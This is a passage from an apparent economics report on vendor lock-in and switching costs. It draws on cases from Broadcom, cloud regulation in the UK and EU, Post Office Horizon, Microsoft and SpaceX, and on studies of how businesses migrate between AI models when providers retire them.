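Broadcom has recently made some effort to win back smaller customers. On 4 November 2026 it announced vSphere Express, a cheaper package limited to 128 processor cores. Fröhlich (2026), in *Vmware*, found a dealer offering it for about €9,631 a year. That is about €75 per core for a customer who uses all 128 and €150 for one who uses half. Each customer may buy only one package and must move to a more expensive product if they outgrow it.

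The episode shows that reputation matters but works slowly. Broadcom had pressed users of its cheapest product to buy the large bundle and dropped thousands of resellers. According to CBINEWS's *VMware推出vSphere Express版* (2026), Broadcom had no suitable resellers left for the new package and had to sell it through distributors instead. The Chinese trade publication expected some former customers to stay away because of their earlier experience. By then nearly three years had passed since the takeover, and the customers who had paid the higher prices did not get their money back.

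Some customers, wary of Broadcom's reputation, had signed three-year contracts before the takeover, and this worked better. The contracts delayed the new prices and gave these customers time to prepare a move. But the protection ended with the contract, and customers who had not prepared by then were as locked in as before.

Rivals can also cover part of the cost of switching. In June 2026 HPE offered new customers up to a year free on its competing software if they bought a three-year licence, so that they would not have to pay for two systems during the move. Burke (2026), in *HPE Unleashes New VM Essentials Incentives*, also describes a migration tool that HPE supplied for $1 in the first year. Such offers reduce the most Broadcom can charge, even to customers who turn them down, but they do little to reduce the staff time needed to convert and test thousands of machines.

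### Cloud computing in Britain

VMware's customers mostly run the software on their own servers or in a partner's data centre, while public cloud customers rent computing and storage from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the public cloud market and published its findings in *Summary of final decision* (2025). These are formal conclusions, unlike the complaints against Broadcom, though Microsoft and Amazon both objected to them.

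The CMA found that less than 1 per cent of customers change cloud provider each year. Some customers use several providers, but even large customers generally spend most of their money with one. The CMA concluded that commercial and technical barriers lock customers into their first choice, despite hearing from customers that cloud companies offered quality and innovation. Low switching could also be a sign of satisfaction.

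Egress fees, which a provider charges for transferring data out of its cloud, were one of these barriers. They most affected smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. The technical barriers included differences between providers' features and a shortage of staff whose skills transfer between clouds. However, the CMA found that discounts for committing to spend a certain amount did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably compete against these discounts.

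Microsoft and Amazon had each earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and the CMA calculated that if prices were 5 per cent above the competitive level, they would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. It offered the 5 per cent as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overcharge.

Microsoft also sells software, such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, that many customers are unwilling or unable to give up. Customers can run these programs in Microsoft's cloud or in a rival's, but Amazon and Google have to pay Microsoft for the right to offer them. The CMA found that this wholesale price could be higher than the price Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. Microsoft can thus use customers' dependence on its software to influence which cloud they choose,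 and those customers may pay more for cloud services as a result.

The inquiry group recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to prioritise these, after both companies agreed to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with others. Under the new terms, British customers can move a single service elsewhere without paying to transfer the data, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The CMA instead opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May. In October it proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct, according to the regulator's page *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It expects to make a final decision by February 2027.

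### The EU Data Act

The EU regulates switching directly through its Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025 and gives customers of cloud services a right to move to another provider or to their own equipment. A contract may not require more than two months' notice. The old provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must also help with the move, keep the service running and hand over the customer's data. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the move costs it, and after that date it may not charge for switching, including for the transfer of data.

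The Act removes the part of the switching cost *s* that the old provider imposes. The customer still pays for its own work, such as redesigning applications and retraining staff. Providers of basic infrastructure must help customers get comparable results from the new service, but providers of more specialised software mainly have to offer open interfaces and data in a usable format. The Act excludes early-termination penalties from its definition of switching charges, so leaving a long contract early can still be expensive.

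The clearest evidence that the Act has had an effect concerns fees. Microsoft was offering free transfers to departing customers by March 2024, two months after the Act became law. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, Google said it had the Act's timetables in mind when it gave customers 60 days to complete a free move. There is much less evidence that more customers have switched. The CMA still found switching rare in July 2025, but its figures may largely predate the free transfers, and the Act did not yet apply.

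The Act does little for a company that runs VMware on its own servers, because it covers cloud services, not software licences. However, Broadcom will keep selling two older editions of vSphere in the European Economic Area, and only there, until 31 October 2027, and will support them for up to a year longer. Fröhlich reports that market observers link this to regulatory pressure, including the Commission's inquiry. If they are right, the inquiry has given customers some time to plan a move, even though it has not yet produced a finding against Broadcom.

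## Critical dependence: suppliers kept after trust was lost

An interruption like the one Tesco warned of in its claim against Broadcom can harm a buyer far more than high prices or an expensive switch to another supplier. A buyer that fears such an interruption may stay with a supplier it no longer trusts.

### The cost of an interruption

Suppose that a service stops without warning, that each day without it costs the buyer *L*, and that a replacement takes *D* days to get running. The buyer then loses

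*L* × *D*.

At £10 million a day, a 210-day interruption costs £2.1 billion. That is 14 times the £150 million that an orderly move to the same replacement might cost, as in the earlier examples, because the buyer would keep using the old service until the new one was ready. In practice, *L* changes from day to day. It may fall as staff find ways to do some of the work by hand, or rise as a backlog grows.

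If the supplier must give *N* days' notice and the buyer starts replacing it at once, the loss falls to *L* × (*D* − *N*). With 120 days' notice the loss would be £900 million, and with 210 days' notice the buyer would pay only for the move. A clause requiring the supplier to keep working during a handover can therefore be worth more than a large discount, provided the supplier is still solvent and willing to honour it.

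A supplier free to stop at will could in theory demand up to £2.1 billion to carry on, whereas the switching cost alone would let it charge a premium of £150 million. Suppliers rarely make such demands, because if they stopped they would lose revenue, damage their reputation and probably be sued. But even a supplier that never raises its price or mentions stopping has some power, because officials who fear an interruption may hesitate to sue it or bar it from other contracts.

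The buyer may also stay when the supplier has done nothing to keep it. Suppose a planned move has a one in ten chance of going wrong and halting the service for 60 days, at £10 million a day. That adds 0.1 × 60 × £10 million = £60 million to the expected cost of leaving, raising it from £150 million to £210 million. A buyer that would gain £180 million from a better supplier would then do better to stay. HMRC reasoned in much the same way when it extended parts of Aspire.

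### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon

In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability in a case that Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters had brought against the Post Office. The judge found that the system was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010, slightly more robust until 2015 and more robust from 2017, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). An appendix to the judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred. Computer Weekly reported that the judge also had "very grave concerns" about the truth of evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier trials.

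Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head in Europe, later told the public inquiry into the scandal that Horizon had had bugs from the start and that these were "well known to all parties", according to the BBC. Whatever individual managers had known earlier, the Post Office had access to a detailed public judgment each time it extended the contract after 2019.

| Extension agreed | Runs until | Value | What the price covered |
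|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | March 2025 at the latest | £42.5 million | Up to two years of software support, without data centres |
| November 2024 | March 2026 | £63 million | £42 million for services and £21 million for upgrades |
| November 2025 | March 2027 | £41 million | Services, including about £3 million for upgrades |

These prices show no clear sign of hold-up. The first cannot be compared with the others because it excluded the data centres, and the yearly price of the services fell slightly between the second and third.

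*IT services* (2021), the Post Office's public notice of the first extension, said that a cloud service from another supplier would replace Fujitsu's data centres by March 2023. The Post Office abandoned that move in 2022–23, according to PublicTechnology's *Post Office to issue 2026 tenders for £120m Horizon deals* (2024).

The Post Office was also building its own replacement for Horizon, New Branch IT (NBIT). Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that NBIT was due by March 2024 at a cost of £200 million, but that estimates later rose to as much as £2 billion. Kemi Badenoch, who had been the minister responsible, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that she did not think NBIT was value for money. The Post Office eventually dropped the project.

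No alternative to Horizon was therefore ready to use, and the Post Office's main attempt to create one had failed.

### A supplier that was reluctant to stay

In November 2023, soon after the delays to NBIT became clear, the Post Office asked Fujitsu to keep supporting Horizon until March 2030. *Fifth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2024) summarises the obstacles Fujitsu listed in its reply. The equipment was past the end of its service life and increasingly likely to fail. Fujitsu would have to renew the leases on the data centre. It also needed to keep a small group of specialists who had worked on Horizon for years, and the scandal made it hard to recruit others.

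By July 2024, the Post Office's Horizon contract with Fujitsu had less than nine months to run. In a letter titled *Exit of the agreement between Post Office Limited*, Walton (2024), the Fujitsu manager in charge of the account, told the Post Office that Fujitsu had not agreed to an extension. Walton asked the Post Office to appoint an exit manager and prepare to run Horizon itself. The Post Office had concentrated on getting an extension rather than preparing for the exit.

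A supplier that says it wants to leave may be seeking better terms. *Notes from Owen Woodley/Neil Brocklehurst 18 July 2024* (Patterson, 2024), an account for colleagues of a meeting with the Post Office's managers, is consistent with Fujitsu either wanting to leave or bargaining. It mentions Fujitsu's wish not to continue beyond March 2025, but also proposes to keep exploring an extension if the Post Office dealt with the ageing equipment and software. The extension agreed that November included the £21 million for upgrades.

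Fujitsu also got rid of its duty to support prosecutions. It had told MPs in 2020 that it would no longer give witness evidence for cases brought by the Post Office. Between February and July 2024, four police forces asked it for statements about the reliability of the current system, and it declined, partly because it was not independent. It tried to make the Post Office say whether each request for Horizon data was for compensation or for investigating a sub-postmaster. The Post Office had not agreed to this by September 2024, but Fujitsu kept supplying the data because stopping would have delayed compensation.

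So Fujitsu used its position mainly to reduce its own legal and technical risks, though some of the changes also protected sub-postmasters. This case fits poorly with steps 3 and 4 of the argument about AI, in which a supplier gains power and uses it against the buyer. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu as heavily as any buyer in the earlier cases, yet Fujitsu seems to have been nearly as keen as the Post Office to end the relationship.

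### Horizon in late 2026

The Post Office has agreed dates for a handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027, according to its announcement *Post Office confirms exit timeline for Fujitsu contract*. Accenture will initially run Horizon unchanged. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* says that knowledge, ways of working and key people will move from Fujitsu. EDS's staff moved to Capgemini in a similar way in 2004.

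The Post Office estimated the value of this work at £269 million over five years. That is about £54 million a year, more than Fujitsu's current fee, though the estimate also covers tasks such as moving Horizon to the cloud. A refusal to pay for an alternative is clearly not why the Post Office is keeping Fujitsu until 2027.

The handover will come after the current extension ends in March 2027. The Post Office warned in 2025 that it might need another six to twelve months. According to a Mirror headline of 10 November 2026, listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, Fujitsu was in line for a further £24.8 million.

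Horizon will probably outlast Fujitsu's contract. The Post Office put off signing for a new till system three times, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). It has since signed, but when it announced the contract it was still working out a timetable and planned to introduce the new system in phases. Some sub-postmasters will therefore keep using Horizon after another company takes charge of it.

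The Post Office may also come to depend on Accenture. The Stack's *Post Office skips tender to spend another £54m with Accenture* describes a separate contract, awarded without competition, under which the Post Office does not have to operate or support the underlying infrastructure itself. The Post Office did not answer The Stack's question about lock-in.

Redress for sub-postmasters had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026 (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*). Fujitsu has said it will discuss a contribution with the government once the inquiry ends. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged it to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). The government is in a weaker position to insist on payment because it needs Fujitsu to keep branches open, but nothing in the record suggests Fujitsu has linked its contribution to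 its continued service.

### Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a weakness in Microsoft's online email service to read the messages of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up by the Department of Homeland Security, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

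The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They used it to forge tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key, but it had stopped replacing such keys manually in 2021, after manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and had not automated the process. The key was only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to open government mailboxes too.

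The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The Board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the key had probably leaked. By November it had admitted to the Board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not publish a correction until March 2024.

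The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive licences. Agencies with cheaper licences could have missed the same attack. A supplier facing stronger competition might have found it harder to charge extra for evidence of break-ins to its own service. Within weeks, under pressure from the government, Microsoft agreed to provide more of these logs at no extra charge.

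Google sold a rival email and office service, so the government had an alternative supplier. But many agencies had built their documents, login systems and security tools around Microsoft's products, and replacing all of these would have taken years. The Board recommended that Microsoft reform and that the government set stricter standards for cloud companies. It did not recommend a general move to other suppliers.

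The government went on to buy more from Microsoft. In 2024 the Pentagon considered requiring its departments to upgrade to a more expensive Microsoft licence with extra security features. Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt objected that this would deepen the Pentagon's dependence on a company with serious security failings. In September 2025 the General Services Administration announced a government-wide agreement with Microsoft and said the discounts could save about $3 billion in the first year. The agreement also gave customers with the top licence free use of Microsoft's AI assistant for up to a year.

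Companies often offer a free first year to win customers who will find it hard to leave. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given government agencies free security upgrades, expecting them to pay once they relied on the upgrades. Microsoft had presented the offer as help for the government after a wave of cyberattacks. It therefore benefited from its position through ordinary selling, without having to threaten to withdraw any service.

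Reforms are also hard to judge without continued scrutiny. Microsoft accepted the Board's criticisms and linked part of its senior managers' pay to security. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees, so the panel that had examined Microsoft most closely could not check the results.

### SpaceX and the Dragon spacecraft

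On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, President Donald Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars would be to end Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. He withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on social media advised both men to cool off.

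At the time, Dragon was the only American spacecraft that NASA could rely on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had paid Boeing to develop a second one, Starliner, to avoid depending on a single company. But Starliner had thruster problems on its first crewed flight in 2024, and NASA brought it back without its two astronauts, who returned in a Dragon in March 2025. Because Starliner did not yet work reliably, it did not shorten *D*. Russia's Soyuz could carry a few Americans but could not easily replace Dragon.

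The military was in a better position. In April 2025 the Space Force had divided 54 future launches among three companies, with 28 going to SpaceX. But one of the other two, Blue Origin, still had to get its rocket certified, and the two could not have taken over SpaceX's share quickly.

The government looked into carrying out Trump's threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that, a few days after the quarrel, an official at the General Services Administration had asked the Pentagon for a list of its SpaceX contracts, and that other agencies received similar requests. Officials concluded that they could not cancel most of the contracts because the work was vital to the Pentagon and NASA. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the government did not publish the review. According to the Washington Post, officials at NASA and the Pentagon also urged SpaceX's competitors to speed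 up work on alternatives.

SpaceX had less to lose from a break with NASA than NASA did. Two days before the quarrel, Musk said he expected the company's revenue for the year to be about $15.5 billion, with about $1.1 billion coming from NASA. But carrying out the threat would also have endangered SpaceX's much larger business with the rest of the government and its private customers' flights on Dragon.

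Carrying out either threat would have seriously harmed the side that made it, which helps explain why neither threat lasted. But Musk made his in anger, not to bargain for better terms. A supplier's interest in continuing to supply protects the buyer only if the person in charge of the supplier takes that interest into account. The Pentagon's reliance on the AI model Claude raised a related problem in 2026.

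### Inertia, embarrassment or sound judgement

Inertia is a plausible reason for keeping a distrusted supplier. It fits the Microsoft case best, because the government had years to start moving some agencies to a rival but mostly renewed and expanded its licences. It fits the Horizon case less well, because the Post Office spent heavily on trying to leave. Patterson says the Post Office put its efforts into replacing Horizon instead of maintaining it. If so, each failed replacement left the Post Office with an older and riskier system.

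Lack of money also contributed. Badenoch told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the Post Office got just enough to survive in "a state of permanent starvation", because ministers would always put schools and hospitals ahead of it in the budget. An organisation that short of money may find it easier to pay for another year's extension than for a replacement that would be cheaper in the long run.

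Shared embarrassment probably did more to keep Fujitsu in place before 2019 than after. The Post Office had prosecuted people using Horizon's figures, and Fujitsu's staff had vouched for those figures in court, so neither could admit to the faults without incriminating itself. Once the judgment was public, keeping Fujitsu became the embarrassing choice. Embarrassment explains little about why Microsoft was kept, since a government panel had already described its failings in detail, and nothing about why SpaceX was kept.

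The best defence of all three buyers is that staying was the right decision at the time. SpaceX's competence was never in question. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), a legal note written for the Post Office shortly before the judgment, observed that the judge considered the current version of Horizon "relatively robust" and seemed to regard the problems as historical. In 2021 the Post Office extended the contract, and its argument was a reasonable one for a short extension. Bringing in another firm, it said, would mean two risky handovers within two or three years, while waiting for the new system would mean only one.

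Horizon's reliability was still in doubt in 2024. In a YouGov survey of nearly 1,000 sub-postmasters, commissioned by the inquiry, 57 per cent reported unexplained discrepancies in the past year and 14 per cent reported missing transactions. Fujitsu's Patterson replied that people used "Horizon" to mean everything on the counter, including card readers and networks supplied by other companies, and that some discrepancies came from innocent mistakes. But he also said he did not know whether Horizon was reliable, according to the BBC's *Fujitsu boss 'does not know' if Horizon is reliable*.

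Each time the contract neared its end, the Post Office may well have been right that it could not leave yet, because a replacement takes several years to build and an extension lasted only one. It could leave eventually only if the work done during each extension brought the replacement closer to completion. But in 2021 it expected to have the replacement, NBIT, by March 2024, about three years away, and by July 2024 the target was the end of 2028, more than four years away.

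Horizon is the closest precedent so far for step 6 of the argument about AI, in which people keep a system they know is faulty because removing it seems worse. Nobody had to defend Horizon against removal, and by the end its supplier was warning that it might fail.

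## What it costs to change AI models

The Post Office has spent years trying to replace Horizon, whereas a programmer can switch many applications from one AI model to another by editing a few lines of code. AI companies regularly force such switches by withdrawing old models. Model migration means making the switch and getting the application to work as well as before. The cost of migration depends mostly on what the user has built around the model.

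### What ties a user to a model

Most businesses that use large language models do so through an AI company's servers. Their software sends text through an interface that the company publishes, and gets text back. The written instructions in the text they send are called the prompt. Some users also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Others turn it into an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as web browsers and databases.

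| What the user has built | What carries over to another model | What the user has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Code that calls the interface | Nearly all of it | The model's name and some settings |
| Prompts | The wording, often with little loss | Tests, and any instructions the new model reads differently |
| A fine-tuned version | The training examples | The training |
| Stored context | The user's own documents, and chat history if the provider allows its export | Whatever the old assistant had learned about the user |
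| Agent tools and permissions | Tools that follow a shared standard | Passwords, access rules and safety checks |
| Security approval | The buyer's own criteria | The review of the new provider and its contract |
| Staff habits | General skill in using AI | Knowledge of one model's particular faults |

Of the things that tie a buyer to an AI model, the interface is usually the weakest. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer, can switch models by changing one string of text.

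None of the fine-tuning carries over to a new model, because the extra training changed the old model's internal numbers. This source of lock-in may matter less than it once did. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning and now rely more on better prompts and on sending different tasks to different models.

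Stored context can tie individuals, as well as businesses, to an AI assistant. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a person who leaves an assistant after several years loses its memory of their preferences and has to start again with a new one. It predicts that a right to take this history elsewhere would weaken the tie, but does not measure how strong the tie is. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, adds that companies that use agents also have to set up permissions, credentials and links to other software when they switch.

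Costa (2026) points out in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* that a company with three AI providers has to carry out three security reviews and negotiate three data-handling agreements. A buyer in a regulated industry may therefore spend far longer getting permission to use a new model than connecting to it.

### What happened when AI companies retired models

When an AI company shuts down a model, every request to it fails, so its users have to switch to another model or do without. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied users' responses by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that mentioned a retired model. The search found 22,555 changes from 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged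 that only 62 per cent were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates.

The amount of work varied greatly with the type of application. These are the median changes:

| Type of application | Cases | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

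The figure for fine-tuned models is the least certain because it is based on 62 cases. Among the migrations the two checkers confirmed, prompt-only applications again needed very little work (2 files and 7 lines). The other three types needed changes to 8 or 9 files and 224 to 411 lines. Agents may therefore be harder to move than the full sample suggests, and fine-tuned models somewhat easier.

Switching models took very little programming time for most of these applications, whereas federal agencies that changed mainframes in the 1970s had to rework whole programs. But lines of code don't measure the work of checking that the new model does the job as well as the old one. Few of these programmers seem to have checked, since only 4.5 per cent of the changes mentioned a set of tests. The sample also includes only publicly available code and largely omits projects that gave up when their model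 disappeared.

Even small migrations were usually late. Kim estimates that programmers made 82 per cent of them after the model's shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Some programmers had probably stopped using the model earlier and were only cleaning up old code, but the checkers classed 40 per cent of the late migrations as repairs to a working product. In one application that identified dog breeds, a hidden error made every answer "Golden Retriever".

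Longer notice helped users migrate before the shutdown. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89 per cent of migrations from its models came after the shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its interfaces, only 13 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown. The earlier formula for the cost of an interruption, *L* × (*D* − *N*), assumes that the buyer starts work as soon as it receives notice. Most of these users did not, so they suffered interruptions that an afternoon's work could have prevented.

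A forced migration is also a chance to leave a supplier. Many federal offices with IBM's old 1400 machines took that chance, but users of retired AI models rarely did. Of the 2,236 changes that named a new model, only 8 per cent moved to a different company, while another 16 per cent added a second company and kept the first. The company retiring a model usually names a successor, and switching to it often requires only changing the model name. Users whose application had broken were no more likely to change companies than other users.

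### Two companies that moved a working product

Verint, an American software company, had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers about 5.3 million questions a month, mostly for call-centre staff. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint's researchers chose a successor. The company's internal review of bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability ruled out many models before testing began. Of the eleven that remained, two could not reliably produce answers in the format that Verint's software required. The researchers dropped others for being too slow or for not clearly improving on the old model.

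They chose Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for most of the work, and an Amazon model for questions that involved reading files. They estimated that the Qwen model answered Verint's own test questions correctly about 10 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku. It was also cheaper, and it was the only finalist available in every region Verint served.

The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. The researchers tried rewriting it by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better. Most of the effort they describe went into judging answers. They graded 146 by hand to check how far they could trust an automatic grader, then used that grader to compare the models. Much of this work can be reused, which matters because Verint has more than a dozen AI products and has to replace the models behind them about once a year.

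Verint left its supplier because it compared the official successor with ten other models. Kim's programmers mostly accepted the successor without comparing it with others. Many of them may therefore have stayed with their provider more because they hadn't tested alternatives than because switching was difficult or expensive.

Tursio, whose software lets people search business databases in ordinary language, had to rewrite its prompts for newer models. It built its product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023 and tuned its prompts until the model passed every test. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98 per cent of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent with GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models followed instructions more literally, so Tursio had to spell out things that the old one had inferred, and some prompts grew from a few lines to a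 page. After these changes, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

A 2 per cent failure rate can be serious in such a product, because each search makes an average of 33 requests to the model. If requests failed independently at that rate, about half of all searches would contain an error. The tests do not show how often customers encountered such errors.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. The company says that migrations now take a couple of weeks because it uses a set of 110 test questions and a fixed procedure. Both companies are describing their own methods and have some reason to present them favourably. Tursio also moved only between OpenAI models, so its experience does not show how long changing provider would take. Still, both cases suggest that a user can lower its switching costs by keeping good tests, much as federal agencies could by writing programs in COBOL.

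### How market shares reversed while few customers left

OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, according to surveys by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Costa summarises. Anthropic's share rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21 per cent. These shifts suggest that the market is not locked in, but Menlo also found that only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

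Total business spending on generative AI grew from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $37 billion in 2025, and in a market growing that fast, a provider can lose share without losing any existing work. If a company keeps spending $1 million a year on one provider's models but starts $3 million of new work with a rival, the first provider's share of that company's spending falls from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. The change in market shares therefore shows that newcomers could win new work, but it doesn't show that customers could move their old work cheaply.

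Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Their January 2026 survey put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent, twice Menlo's figure. Some of the gap is due to the samples. Menlo questioned about 500 American decision-makers, while Andreessen Horowitz questioned 100 executives at very large companies around the world and excluded AI coding start-ups, which are heavy users of Anthropic's models. But Costa notes that the rest of the gap is in the direction one would expect from each firm's investments. Both surveys show that OpenAI has been losing share to Anthropic and Google.

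Wang and colleagues also say that "switching costs are rising", because many OpenAI customers still use older models that they adopted early and that "work well enough". Those customers may be locked in, or they may just be satisfied, and an investor in the largest incumbent benefits if people believe its customers will stay. Costa, who argues that companies need better tools for managing several AI providers at once, has a different interest, since he works in AI consulting and IT services.

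### Whether using several models protects a buyer

In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81 per cent of companies were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. The bank JPMorgan built an internal system for more than 200,000 employees that can use models from different companies, because it did not want to be "beholden to any one model provider". Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, at first used only OpenAI's models. It added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025, after seven models beat its original system in Harvey's own tests.

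A company can have three AI suppliers and still lack a second source. Harvey found that one model was best at drafting and another at analysing cases before trial. If a company gives each model the work it does best, it may have no tested replacement for any of them. Costa argues that buyers treat the models as complements, not substitutes. But a company that has already approved three providers and connected them to its systems has done some of the work needed to move tasks between them.

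The American government took this approach in August 2025, when it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency, and Google charged $0.47. These look like the low opening prices that Farrell and Klemperer describe. An agency that tries all three will be in a better position at renewal than one that builds everything on the cheapest.

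### What OpenRouter's customers do

OpenRouter publishes how much text each model processes, counted in tokens, which are pieces of words. These figures measure what customers actually use, so they avoid some of the problems with surveys.

Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can offer, handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. The rest went to open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Open models achieved about 90 per cent of closed models' performance but cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Taboga, who takes these figures from an earlier study, describes the price gap as about sixfold, but these averages differ by a factor of about eight.

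Taboga treats the gap as evidence that customers pay for reliability, integration and avoiding migration costs. But migration costs can explain only a small part of the gap on a marketplace where customers can change models by editing one string. Differences in quality are a more likely explanation. A model that does 90 per cent as well on average may still fail at the hardest tasks, which may be the ones customers pay most for.

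Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 62 per cent of tokens in one week of January 2026 but only 23 per cent in one week of July. Their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, but traffic to other models grew much faster. Taboga also cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Switching costs evidently did not stop customers from using cheaper models once the saving was large enough. Because open models are cheaper, the closed models' share of revenue would have been higher than their share of tokens.

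Zhang and colleagues look at revenue for each version of a model. A leading version loses half its share within about twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from other companies take about four-fifths of what it loses, or about two-thirds under a different definition of a leading version. The half-life of a version's share is nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and there is no decline in translation.

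*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an earlier study of three model releases in early 2025, found more customer loyalty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on rivals. Demand for Claude held up even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Fradkin suggests that customers may have valued qualities the test didn't measure, liked the brand, or used tools that worked better with Claude. The later study covers far more releases over a longer period, so it is a better guide to what usually happens.

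OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers of applications, including coding agents, who chose a marketplace because they wanted to be able to switch. They pay as they go and often use several models in the same product. Large enterprises mostly buy elsewhere, and they have negotiated contracts, security reviews and systems tested with one model. Zhang and colleagues expect them to migrate more slowly. The OpenRouter figures therefore probably show the upper end of how fast business customers switch, and Menlo's 11 per cent is closer to the rate for large companies.

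Suppliers on OpenRouter also show little sign of raising prices for established customers. Developers rarely change the price of a closed model after release, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 per cent a year. Step 3 of the argument about AI, in which bargaining power shifts to the supplier, has mostly not happened in this part of the market so far.

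### Whether AI will do the work of switching

Several economists expect AI to reduce switching costs throughout the software industry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed argument. Customers stay with a bank, payroll service or accounting system mainly because leaving is a nuisance. Someone has to convert the records, reconnect other software, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is reliable. Each of these tasks has a clear test of success, such as whether the data arrived or the payment went through. AI agents can therefore learn to do them, and as agents get cheaper, the cost of switching falls towards zero.

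*The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further, arguing that companies will be able to change providers instantly if they can create small AI agents for almost nothing. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) is more cautious, and says the outcome depends on whether agents can work freely across the open web or only inside systems that a few companies control. A supplier that wants to keep its customers has a reason to block other companies' agents from its systems.

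Catalini and colleagues accept that some lock-in will remain. A customer may be unable to export the history that made a service useful, or its trading partners may refuse to move. Mistakes may also be so costly that the customer has to check everything. An agent could move a company's payroll to a new provider, but the company would still be liable for any errors in its tax filings.

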